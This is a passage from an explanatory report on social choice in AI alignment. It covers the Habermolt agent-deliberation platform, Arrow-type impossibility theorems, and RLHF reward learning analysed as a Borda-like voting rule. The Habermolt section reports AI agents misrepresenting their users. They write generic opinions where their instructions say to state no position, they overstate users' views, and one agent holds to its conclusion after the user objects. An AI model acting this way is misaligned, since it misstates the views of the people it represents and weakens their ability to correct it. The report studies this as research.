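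When an agent proposes a new statement on Habermolt, the other agents haven't ranked it yet, so the platform inserts it in the middle of each of their rankings until they next review it. This placement is another kind of guess, and it can affect the result, although Low and colleagues call it an unbiased starting position. Until those reviews, the new statement, whatever it proposes, beats any rival that most agents had placed in the lower half of their rankings.

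### Did the agents sound like their users?

Low and colleagues had no record of what each user would have written, so they measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were. They converted each opinion into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Agents that mostly repeat their model's default view would produce similar opinions even if their users disagreed.

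| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| Submitted by an agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory in one deliberation began with the words "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents in that deliberation had at least 200 characters of memory about their users. The platform tells agents to say they have no clear position when the memory doesn't cover a topic, but apparently many wrote a generic opinion instead. Opinions from agents with longer memories were, if anything, slightly more alike (a correlation of 0.15).

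This looks like the loss of variety in simulated surveys, but the comparison with interviews is weak. It includes only 33 interview-based opinions, all from users who chose to be interviewed and who may have picked topics where people disagree more. A distinctive opinion can also misrepresent the user. A fairer test would randomly assign users to a topic interview or to memory alone, then ask them which opinions they accept as their own.

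### Representative or useful?

Low and colleagues also evaluated the platform's winning statements from ten deliberations by comparing them with statements produced by nine other methods. To assess representativeness, two language model judges compared each statement with one that a single model had written from all the opinions, and decided which was closer to each agent's profile and opinion. The judges also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a bare principle to 5 for something like a draft law. The table shows four of the ten methods, with the GPT-5.4 mini judge's score first and the Claude Haiku 4.5 judge's second.

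| Method | Share of comparisons won | Actionability, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's process with the Schulze method | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| The same rankings with a Bradley–Terry model | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One model, told to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model, standard prompt (the baseline) | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between how representative a statement is and how specific it is. Habermolt's process produced the most representative statements, but they were vague, even though the platform instructs agents to rank vague statements low. Naming who should do what by when makes a statement more useful, but it also gives people more to disagree with. Low and Duys compare the process to a popularity contest, which bland statements win because nobody objects to them.

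The size of the trade-off depends heavily on the judge. The GPT judge rated a single model's statements as much less representative when the model was told to be specific. The Claude judge rated those specific statements as nearly as representative as Habermolt's and almost twice as actionable. It is hard to know which judge is right, because there were only ten deliberations and no human judges. A council might reasonably prefer a specific statement with slightly less support over a popular one that commits it to nothing.

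The choice of voting rule seemed to matter less than who wrote the statements and with what instructions. A Bradley–Terry model, which scores each statement by how often agents rank it above the others, did only slightly worse here than the Schulze method. If every agent ranks every statement, it produces the same order as the Borda count, and Kahng and colleagues' results suggest that it should be more robust than the Schulze method to errors in predicted rankings. Habermolt's agents also proposed and ranked statements over several weeks, while most of the other methods produced theirs in one go, so the extra time may account for some of the platform's advantage.

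### Corrections that rarely come

Habermolt's main safeguard against misrepresentation is that users can correct their agents, but few do. Of 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The platform sends a weekly email showing something the agent has done that the user is likely to disagree with. Low and Duys suspect that people don't check because the deliberations don't change anything that matters to them. Users who never return may be satisfied, indifferent or unaware of what their agent has written, so a low revision rate isn't evidence of accuracy. (Whether silence can count as consent is a separate question.)

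Low and colleagues collected 15 complaints that users had made to their agents, which give some idea of what goes wrong. About half came after an email that pointed out risky contributions. Some users thought the agent had overstated their views, and one changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted the agent to mention a second option they also supported, and one couldn't understand the agent's expert prose. The agents' instructions to open with a clear claim, avoid hedging and not present both sides may partly explain the overstatement. These instructions should make opinions more distinctive, but they misrepresent people who agree with reservations.

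The 15 complaints came from 12 exchanges between a user and an agent, and in three of those exchanges the user gave up without saving a new version. In one of these three, the user objected to an argument for world government by citing the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent conceded the historical point but kept its conclusion, and the user left.

Correcting an agent usually updates its memory, which affects what it writes in future, but opinions it has already submitted elsewhere stay as they are. If an agent has misrepresented its user in 20 deliberations, the user has to find and fix each one. The platform also doesn't record whether a user is fixing a mistake or has changed their mind, so the number of revisions would be a poor measure of the agent's accuracy.

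### Combining the two approaches

Jarrett and colleagues could compare each simulated critique with the one the person wrote, while keeping the question, the draft and the mediator the same. Any consistent difference in the final statement must therefore come from the replacement. Habermolt has no such comparison, so when 36 agents start their opinions with the same words, nobody can tell how many of their users would have disagreed. But a replacement experiment ends when the researchers have their data, so it can't show that people rarely check what their agents do, that errors accumulate across deliberations or that some users might send in several agents.

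A live platform could provide the missing comparison by asking a random sample of users to write their own opinions and rank the statements before they see what their agents have done. It could then calculate the result twice, once with the users' contributions and once with the agents', and ask the users which winning statement they prefer. This would test the payoff standard with real people's judgements instead of a model's estimates. It would take up some of the time that the agents are supposed to save, but only for the sampled users.

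## Impossibility theorems for representative mechanisms and what they imply

Even if the planning office knew how every resident ranked every option, it would still need a rule for combining the rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can meet all five of a set of conditions that each look modest. Other researchers have extended his theorem to decisions made from samples or through representatives. The theorems hold, but they don't prove the much broader claim, which some of these researchers make, that no democratic procedure can align one AI system with everybody.

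### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's framework has a fixed set of options and a finite number of people. Each person i has a ranking Rᵢ, which may include ties, and a rule f turns the profile ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ into a collective preference. The table gives the five conditions, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014). There, x Pᵢ y means that person i strictly prefers x to y, and x P y means that the group does.

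| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule accepts any combination of rankings | f is defined for every ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | f⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ is complete and transitive |
| Weak Pareto (unanimity) | If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group | if x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y |
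| Non-dictatorship | No single person's strict preferences always prevail | there is no j such that x Pⱼ y always implies x P y |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y | if each Rᵢ agrees with R\*ᵢ on {x, y}, then f⟨Rᵢ⟩ agrees with f⟨R\*ᵢ⟩ on {x, y} |

Majority voting on each pair of options satisfies unanimity, non-dictatorship and independence. But it produces no ranking on the three ballots from the start of this report (A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B), because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

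A rule could still return a ranking by overruling one of the three majorities. Suppose it ranks A over B over C. Only voter 1 prefers A to C, so voter 1 has prevailed over the other two on that pair. Independence then requires the rule to rank A above C in every profile where voter 1 does and the others don't, whatever anyone thinks of B.

Now change the ballots. Voter 1 ranks A over C over B, while the other two put C first and order A and B however they like. The group puts A above C, because voter 1 does. It puts C above B, because everyone does. It must therefore put A above B, even if both of the other voters prefer B. By independence, voter 1 now gets their way whenever they prefer A to B. Repeating the step for the remaining pairs makes voter 1 a dictator. Overruling one of the other majorities would have done the same for voter 2 or voter 3. (The full proof also deals with ties and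 with larger groups.)

Each condition seems reasonable alone, but Arrow himself called them "value judgments", so the theorem leaves open which of them to give up.

### Perfect predictions leave the problem in place

The cycle remains even if a model predicts all three ballots correctly, because it comes from the voters' preferences and not from prediction error. More accurate simulation can keep a rule from being applied to the wrong profile, but it can't create a rule that satisfies all five conditions.

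A serious objection to this is that the rule may not need to handle every possible profile. Arrow required it to because designers usually choose a rule before they know what people want. If a model already knew, the rule would have to handle only one profile. The independence condition restricts how a rule's results can differ between profiles, so it has no effect when there is only one. The economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson defended a single-profile approach of this kind, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's theorem does not limit it.

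But if the one true profile is the three-voter cycle, the office still needs a reason to pick A, B or C, and the rankings alone don't provide one. Theorists also proved single-profile versions of Arrow's result in 1976. These replace independence with a neutrality condition, which requires the group to order x and y the same way as z and w if people divide over both pairs in exactly the same way. That condition is easy to reject, because a transfer from a rich man to a poor one can divide people exactly as a transfer in the other direction does, and few would want to treat the two alike.

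An office that uses predictions also has practical reasons to consider more than one profile. Its predictions may be slightly wrong, so it needs to know what the rule would do if the true profile differed slightly. It will probably also use the same rule again next year, when the profile may have changed.

Accurate prediction can help in one way, by showing that residents' actual rankings produce no majority cycle, in which case majority comparison produces a ranking on that occasion.

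### Decisions from a sample

Arrow's framework assumes that the rule receives everyone's complete ranking. Large online consultations, where most of the possible votes are missing, don't come close. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, describes a framework for decisions like this, with four parts:

- Issues. Each issue has a fixed number of possible outcomes. A probability distribution over the issues reflects their importance and determines how often each one comes up in the sample.
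- A population. For each issue, the population is a distribution that gives the share of people who hold each possible ranking of the outcomes.
- A sample. Each entry pairs a randomly drawn issue with one randomly drawn person's ranking of its outcomes.
- A candidate space. This is the set of results the mechanism may return, where a result is a collective ranking for every issue at once.

The candidate space is usually smaller than the set of all conceivable results. For example, a city that can afford only one new tram line can't approve three. In AI alignment, the sample is the set of annotators' comparisons, and the candidate space contains the behaviours that training can produce.

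For yes/no issues, the natural mechanism is to choose the result that agrees with the most votes in the sample. The risk is overfitting, in which a result fits the sampled votes by luck and does worse in the population. Qiu uses a standard theorem from machine learning to work out how many votes prevent this:

|S| ≥ (c / ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here |S| is the number of sampled votes, ε is the tolerated error, δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it, and c is a constant. If the sample is this large, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's agreement with the sample is within ε of its agreement with the population. The chosen candidate is then at most 2ε worse than the best one available, because its agreement may be overestimated by up to ε and the best candidate's underestimated by up to ε.

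V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible the candidate space is. It is the largest number of issues on which the space contains every combination of yes and no. If the office can approve or reject each of ten projects independently, V is 10. If it has to approve projects from cheapest to most expensive until it reaches some limit, V is 1, because for any two projects it can't approve the more expensive one and reject the cheaper. A more flexible space needs a larger sample because it contains more results that could fit the sample by chance.

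Because ε is squared in the bound, the required sample grows quickly as the tolerated error shrinks. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. If opinion is evenly divided, a poll of 100 people has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and halving that error takes 400 people. In Qiu's bound, halving ε multiplies 1/ε² by four and also raises log(1/ε) slightly. With V at 10 and δ at 5%, reducing the tolerated error from 10 points to 5 raises the required sample by a factor of about 4.4. Because c is unspecified, the bound can show how fast the required number of residents grows, but not the number itself.

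Qiu proves a similar bound for issues with more than two outcomes, using rules that score each result against each sampled ranking. The required sample size then grows roughly in proportion to the number of issues and the number of outcomes.

So a modest sample can be enough to make good decisions for a large population, provided the votes are drawn at random from that population. Simulated votes, however, are drawn from a model's version of it. Claude underestimated the Democratic share among men by more than ten points, and simulating more men would only have made that wrong estimate more precise.

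### The weak and strong theorems

Arrow's conditions need adapting to this setting, because a mechanism that uses a random sample can be unlucky. Qiu requires each condition to hold with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−α|S|), where α is a positive constant, so the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. (The paper prints the exponent without its minus sign, which would make the probability negative.) The axioms are:

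- Probabilistic Pareto efficiency. Take two available results that are identical except that x and y have changed places on one issue. If the whole population prefers x to y, the mechanism must not choose the result that puts y higher.
- Weak probabilistic independence. Take two populations that differ only in their views on one issue, and in which the same share of people prefer x to y on that issue. The mechanism must order x and y the same way for both.
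- Weak probabilistic convergence. Unless the population is split exactly evenly between x and y, the mechanism must settle on one order for them. It doesn't have to be the majority's.

A separate axiom against dictators is unnecessary because the sample doesn't record who cast which vote, so the mechanism can't favour any particular person. It also can't let a group smaller than half the population decide a pair in both directions, since another group of the same size would have the same power.

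The weak theorem states that no mechanism satisfies all three axioms for every population when each issue has at least three outcomes and every combination of rankings is available. The proof reduces the problem to Arrow's. It divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs, each internally unanimous, and treats each bloc as one voter. The odd number prevents ties, so convergence makes the mechanism behave like an ordinary voting rule once the sample is large enough.

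The strong theorem covers restricted candidate spaces and uses the concept of a cyclically privileged issue. The order "x above y" is privileged on an issue if, whenever an available result puts y above x, swapping those two gives another available result. An issue is cyclically privileged if its privileged orders form a cycle through three or more outcomes, such as x above y, y above z, and z above x.

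Suppose A means closing the streets at weekends, B means closing them all week and C means leaving them open. If the office may return any of the six rankings, every swap is available, so arrows run both ways between every pair. These arrows include a loop from A to B to C and back to A, which makes the issue cyclically privileged. Suppose instead that a court has ruled that the city must cut traffic, so C has to come last. Only two rankings remain, A over B over C and B over A over C. The office can still swap A and B, so arrows run both ways between them. There are also arrows from A and B to C, because no available ranking has C above either of them. But no arrow leaves C, so no loop includes all three options.

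The strong theorem states that if at least one issue is cyclically privileged, no mechanism satisfies the Pareto axiom and strong versions of independence and convergence. The strong versions can be used in any candidate space but apply only to pairs whose two orders are both privileged, so a mechanism doesn't fail them because of a restriction it can't change. Strong independence also allows the two populations to differ on any number of issues. In the court example, a simple majority vote between A and B satisfies all three axioms.

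The proof shows why the loop matters. Let all six rankings be available, and let two thirds of the population prefer A to B. The mechanism must settle on an order. If it put B above A, one third of the population would already have beaten the rest, so suppose it puts A above B. The two-thirds group then prevails on every pair, by the same steps that made voter 1 a dictator. Now give people these rankings:

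| Share of the population | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2/9 | A over B over C |
| 4/9 | C over A over B |
| 3/9 | B over C over A |

A is still above B, so C must be below A, above B or both. If C is below A, the 2/9 of the population who prefer A to C have prevailed against everyone else. If C is above B, the 4/9 who prefer C to B have done so. Either group's power then extends to every pair, although both groups are smaller than half the population. These rankings form a Condorcet cycle across the population, with majorities of 6/9, 5/9 and 7/9. The argument fails when C has to come last, because C is then below A as a result of the court ruling, and nobody has gained any power from it.

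Qiu illustrates privileged orders with a jury that must recommend acquittal, community service or prison for each of three defendants, who are charged respectively with a $5,000 burglary, a $50,000 burglary and fraud. The jury thinks it unfair to punish the smaller burglary more harshly than the larger. It can therefore always make the first defendant's sentence milder but can't always make it harsher, so the arrows on that issue run one way. The fraud case is unconnected to the others, so every ranking of its three outcomes is possible, and that one case is enough for the theorem to apply to the whole trial.

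Restricting the results can therefore avoid the impossibility. For any pattern of arrows without a loop of three, Qiu constructs one candidate space with at least those arrows, and a mechanism that works in it. It is unknown whether every candidate space without such a loop has a working mechanism.

The restriction can also override a unanimous preference. If all the residents wanted to leave the streets open, the court ruling would still put C last, and this would not violate the Pareto axiom, which compares only available results. Whoever set the limits would have made the decision. Qiu suggests that tendencies a language model acquires in early training, such as a preference for default answers, could restrict what later training can achieve, but adds that these tendencies are less clear-cut than a jury's. Developers who escaped the theorem this way would be relying on limits that no voter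 had chosen.

### One representative for a whole group

AI systems often merge people into groups. Chandak and colleagues trained one model for each country, and Gudiño-Rosero had simulated lawmakers write one statement for each party. Any such scheme is open to gerrymandering, which means drawing district boundaries to change who wins. Suppose four of nine residents want A and five want B, and they are divided into three neighbourhoods of three. A wins two neighbourhoods by 2 to 1, and B wins the third by 3 to 0. If each neighbourhood sends one representative, A wins by 2 to 1 even though most residents want B.

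Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, asks whether a better rule could prevent this. The rule first combines the rankings in each block of people. It then assigns the block's collective ranking to every member of the block and combines everything again. A rule f has representative consistency if, for any group J and any way of dividing it into blocks K₁ to Kₘ, this gives the same result as combining the original rankings directly:

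f(J) = f( f(K₁) for each member of K₁, …, f(Kₘ) for each member of Kₘ )

Mori proved that, with at least four options, no rule satisfies representative consistency, weak Pareto, anonymity and neutrality together. The theorem assumes a countably infinite pool of people, though each group that votes is finite, so the rule has to work for finite groups of any size. The proof needs the infinite pool because it builds on an older theorem that also needs it. The theorem doesn't settle whether a rule could satisfy all four conditions for ordinary rankings in a fixed, finite population.

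A second theorem shows that the same four conditions conflict even with a finite pool and only three options. It assumes that people can also rank lotteries, such as a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of C, which reveals how strongly each person prefers one option to another relative to their other preferences.

When there are only two or three options to rank, some rules satisfy all four conditions, but they are of little use. With two options, the only such rule declares a tie whenever anyone disagrees, so one person could force a tie against 999 others.

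The Borda count can produce a different result when voters are grouped into blocks. In Mori's example, one voter prefers x to everything else, another is indifferent among all the options, and the third prefers y to everything else. When all three votes are counted together, x and y tie. If the first two voters form a block, the block ranks x first. The rule then counts both voters as supporters of x, even though one is indifferent, so x wins.

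This suggests a remedy outside Mori's framework, which lets each block pass on only a single ranking. If each block reported its members' Borda points, the totals would be the same however the office grouped its residents. An AI representative for a neighbourhood should therefore report how opinion there is divided, not just the overall view. The theorem also requires consistency across every possible grouping, which is more than an office needs if it fixed its neighbourhoods long ago for unrelated reasons. But software can regroup a simulated population by age, income or postcode in seconds, so anyone who uses group representatives should check whether the result holds under a few other groupings.

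### Mishra's argument

The best-known application of these ideas to language models is Mishra (2023), *AI Alignment and Social Choice*. Training on feedback from many people requires some way of combining their preferences. By Arrow's theorem, any rule that satisfies unanimity and independence and always returns a ranking must have a dictator. Mishra infers that there is "no unique voting protocol" for aligning AI systems democratically. Mishra then uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to reach a stronger conclusion, that a system aligned with everyone's values will always violate some of an individual user's private ethical preferences. Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build systems "narrowly aligned" with particular groups.

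The argument starts correctly from the fact that standard training combines conflicting preferences, as Halpern and colleagues describe. Its inference from Arrow's theorem is weaker, because the theorem doesn't rule out equal treatment. The Borda count treats everyone equally, respects unanimity and always returns a ranking, and it violates only Arrow's independence condition. A developer who accepts that violation can give every annotator the same weight.

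Arrow's theorem also does not concern uniqueness. Reasonable rules do disagree, but Mishra's example of this contains a slip. In the example, 30% of people rank three outputs 1-2-3, 45% rank them 2-3-1, and 25% rank them 3-1-2. Mishra writes that plurality rule selects output 1 and majority rule selects output 2. Output 2 actually wins under plurality rule, with 45% of first choices. Output 1 wins if output 3, which has the fewest first choices, is eliminated and its supporters' votes go to their second choice. Comparing the outputs in pairs by majority vote selects no winner, because the result is a cycle.

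Sen's theorem concerns rights. Suppose at least two people should each be able to decide between two options on a private matter, such as the colour of their own walls. Sen proved that no rule can guarantee these rights and also respect unanimity for every possible profile of preferences.

Mishra applies this to three outputs about a political party: (1) it is fascist, (2) it is not fascist, and (3) it is complicated. Person A ranks them 3-1-2 and person B ranks them 2-3-1. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, which leads to an inconsistency. But the ranking 2-3-1 satisfies both conditions. It also respects unanimity, because A and B agree only that 3 is better than 1.

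The example works if B's ranking is 1-2-3 instead. Let A decide between outputs 1 and 3, and B between outputs 2 and 3. A's preference rules out output 1, and B's rules out output 3. Both people prefer output 1 to output 2, so unanimity rules out output 2, and no output is left to choose.

Even in this form, the theorem doesn't justify the word "always", because Sen showed only that some profiles produce a conflict. It is also doubtful that a chatbot's output is a private matter in Sen's sense. Whether a chatbot tells everyone that a party is fascist is a public matter, which no single user has a right to decide. If each user sees only their own answers, the chatbot can answer each of them differently. When users care only about their own answers, giving each of them what they want respects both rights and unanimity. A conflict arises only if some people also care about what others read.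 Some do, and developers have good reasons to refuse some private requests, such as those that could endanger other people. But these are disagreements about where private matters end, and the theorem can't settle them because it takes those boundaries as given.

Building a separate system for each group doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem either, because three members of one group can disagree about three options just as three strangers can. Separate systems help only if people within a group have more similar preferences than the population as a whole.

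The recommendation to disclose voting rules still holds, because it depends only on the fact that different rules give different results on the same feedback, not on any impossibility theorem.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) mention Mishra only in a footnote, but their reading of Arrow's theorem amounts to a reply. They take it to mean that, when people supply only rankings, a rule must give up independence to avoid dictators and individual vetoes. Many rules remain, and social choice theory exists largely to compare them. Mishra sees the fact that these rules can give different results as an obstacle to democratic alignment, while Conitzer and colleagues see it as a reason to choose the rule openly instead of leaving it implicit, as current training methods do.

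They propose several ways to do it. A jury could rank the responses to each prompt, and an explicit voting rule could combine the rankings before any training. Or, each time someone used the chatbot, a model could predict how a representative range of people would rate a set of candidate responses, and a voting rule could pick the winner. The second proposal depends on accurate simulation, so it has the same problems as simulated voters, but it also makes the voting rule easy to inspect and change.

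*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) still takes the pessimistic reading. It cites Qiu for the claim that setting alignment targets by democratic representation faces impossibilities like Arrow's, and adds that fairly aligning a single system with several parties is "impossible as such". Qiu concludes more mildly that the theorems reveal trade-offs that designers should manage explicitly.

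### What each way out gives up

Giving up independence is the most common choice. Suppose three voters rank four options A-B-C-D, B-A-C-D and B-A-C-D. The Borda count gives three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last, so B has eight points and A has seven. If voter 1 moves B to the bottom, B falls to six points and A wins, although no voter has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. The Borda count therefore violates independence, and voter 1 has a reason to lie. Someone with an AI representative could do the same by exaggerating their dislike of B in the interview.

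A voting rule can keep some of the benefits of independence without satisfying it. The Schulze method, for example, protects against near-copies of an option. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split evenly and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. A narrower axiom, independence of clones, rules this out and is compatible with Arrow's other conditions, though the Borda count violates it.

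The same choice arises when a group answers connected questions instead of ranking options. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe three experts who judge whether greenhouse gases will pass a certain level, whether passing it would leave the Arctic Ocean ice-free, and whether the ocean will be ice-free. The first expert says yes to all three questions. The second says yes only to the first question, and the third only to the second. A majority therefore accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Dietrich and List proved that when three or more issues are connected in this way, no rule can satisfy six plausible conditions. They consider independence among the easiest of the six to question, since opinions about the premises seem relevant to the conclusion. But they also proved that any rule that drops independence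 and still accepts every consistent set of judgements sometimes lets people gain by misreporting their views.

Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to collect more than rankings. If people grade each option, for example from "excellent" to "terrible", ordering the options by median grade satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions, including independence. The median is also harder to manipulate than the average. If two people rate a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3, the third can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting a 0, but the median stays at 6. However, people must mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If they don't, grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies.

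Similarly, Sen showed that measuring how strongly people feel doesn't help unless one person's strength of preference can be compared with another's. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) presents methods that, once utilities are available, maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. These methods also assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features, much like the scoring formulas in the food rescue project.

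A lottery gives up a deterministic result. The simplest lottery picks one person at random and adopts their ranking. It treats everyone equally and respects unanimity, and if 55% of people prefer A to B, A has a 55% chance of finishing above B whatever anyone thinks of C. Qiu's convergence axiom excludes it, because the result stays random however large the sample is. A lottery seems a poor way to make a one-time decision such as whether to close a street, since an option that 90% of people oppose could win. It is less strange for a chatbot that answers the same question millions of times. Conitzer and colleagues point out that language models already vary their answers at random, and that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair to the other side.

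Instead of giving a single output, a rule can also choose several responses that together reflect what people want, or developers can build several systems. According to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), researchers also proved in 2024 that a single reward model can't serve diverse groups equitably, so they proposed a mixture of reward models. But some decisions allow only one result. The street is either open to cars or closed, and a national government may want one system for all its citizens. Conitzer and colleagues also warn that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily and conflict with each other.

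Finally, the problem may not arise if people's preferences have some structure. Suppose the council has to choose between 0, 2 and 7 car-free days a week. One resident wants as few as possible, another wants as many as possible, and a third prefers 2, then 7, then 0. These preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each resident has a favourite number and likes the others less as they get further from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority comparison always produces a ranking with the median voter's favourite first, which here is 2 days. When preferences over three options are single-peaked, the middle option is nobody's last choice. In the Condorcet cycle each option is somebody's last choice, so no arrangement of the options along a line makes the preferences single-peaked. Morreau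 (2025) leaves this as an exercise in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

This approach gives up the unrestricted domain, which may do no harm if the excluded profiles never occur. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that classical guarantees usually concern the worst case and don't account for how real preferences are distributed. An impossibility theorem shows that every rule fails on some profile, but not how often such profiles occur.

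The simulations described so far are poorly suited to checking whether a population's preferences contain a cycle, because they tend to erase disagreement within groups and miss people with unusual combinations of views. In the 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 example, a model that predicted the most common ranking for everybody would produce unanimous support for C over A over B. The simulated preferences would contain no cycle, even though 5/9 of the real population prefers B to C.

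## Reward learning as a voting rule and the axioms it breaks

Developers who train a chatbot on human feedback choose a loss function, which measures how badly a reward model's scores fit the annotators' choices. The loss function also determines how disagreements among annotators are resolved, so it acts as a voting rule, though developers seldom choose it as one. Identifying that rule makes it possible to evaluate training by the axioms that theorists use for elections.

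### Why the scores follow Borda

The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two responses' scores, r(y) and r(z), into a prediction:

P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts 73%. Training looks for the scores that minimise a total penalty over all the comparisons:

loss = sum of log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

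A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower.

Suppose the planning office asks five residents to compare three possible chatbot answers about car-free streets. Three residents rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A beats B by 3 to 2, but B has more Borda points. The table gives the scores that minimise the loss if the residents compare every pair. Only the gaps between scores matter, so C's score is set at 0.

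| Response | Borda points | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 7 | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 2 | 20% | 0 |

These scores predict that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. They also predict that 82% prefer B to C, when everybody does. The two errors offset each other, because B's predicted shares add up to 140%, the same as its actual shares of 40% and 100%.

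The totals match in every such case. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which gives, for every response y:

sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of P(y preferred to z)

The right-hand side is y's Borda score, up to a constant factor. If r(y) is greater than r(x), the fitted model gives y a better chance than x of beating any third response, and a better than even chance of beating x. The left-hand side is therefore larger for y than for x, and so is the Borda score. Ranking the responses by r thus gives the same order as the Borda count.

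The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. If some responses appear in more comparisons than others, the Borda score gives more weight to comparisons against them. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on it long before language models existed, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) applied the result to human feedback.

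### Majority labels

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects first replace the annotators' individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. A 3–2 win counts as much as a 5–0 win, so B gets no extra credit for beating C unanimously.

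Either winner is defensible. Most residents rank A first, while B is the only response that nobody ranks last. For this reason, critics say that Borda rewards blandness. But a developer who takes majority votes to clean up noisy data may not realise that doing so can change the winner.

Majority labels also flip easily when opinion is close. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from real feedback data, and the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Kahng and colleagues' results on predicted ballots also suggest that small errors can reverse a narrow majority more easily than a clear Borda lead.

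### Near-duplicate responses

Suppose C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B. If the office had offered only A and B, A would have won by 3 to 2. Adding C makes B win, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The Borda count violates independence of clones, and this reversal is hard to defend because C adds no new position. Such reversals are also likely in practice, since language models write the responses that annotators compare and often produce the same answer in several wordings.

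Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define an axiom for this, robustness to approximate clones. For any tolerance δ, however small, there must be a distance ε such that adding a response y′ within ε of an existing response y has two effects:

- y and y′ get nearly the same score: |r_new(y) − r_new(y′)| ≤ δ
- no existing response z changes much: |r_new(z) − r_old(z)| ≤ δ

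They proved that standard training violates this axiom and that a weighted loss satisfies it. Each response gets a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. The loss then multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the weights of both responses. In one of their examples, the possible responses fill a square and the data contains three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third corner gives the pair weights of 0.025 and 0.395. Their combined weight of 0.42 is only slightly larger than the original 0.375, and the other two weights hardly change.

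A small example shows how the weights help. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by 2 to 1, so all three have the same Borda score. If a copy of Z is added that people can't tell from the original, Y wins because it has gained an opponent it beats, while X has gained one it loses to. Y also wins under the Copeland rule. If Z and its copy each get half of Z's old weight, the tie returns.

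With these weights, A still doesn't come first in the planning office's example. If A has a weight of 1/2 and B and C have 1/4 each, B's weighted share of wins is 0.575 and A's is 0.55 (counting a response as tied with itself). Procaccia and colleagues' guarantee assumes that people judge near-duplicates almost equally, so that about half of them would choose C over B. Here all five choose B over C, and a ranking doesn't record how slight the difference is.

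Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, romance scored highest until the researchers added near-copies to the data, and then art scored highest. With the weighted loss, the scores barely changed. The test shows that near-copies can change the result, but the researchers added them deliberately and don't say how common they are in real feedback.

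The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity. A developer who uses the weighted loss no longer has to search for duplicates, but still has to decide what counts as one. Procaccia and colleagues turned each text into a list of numbers and used the distance between the lists. Two plans for car-free streets that differ only in an exemption for carers might be very close on such a measure, even though the exemption could be all a resident cares about.

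### Strategic answers

The three residents who prefer A could get it by lying. If two of them rank B last, B drops from seven points to five, C rises to four, and A wins with six.

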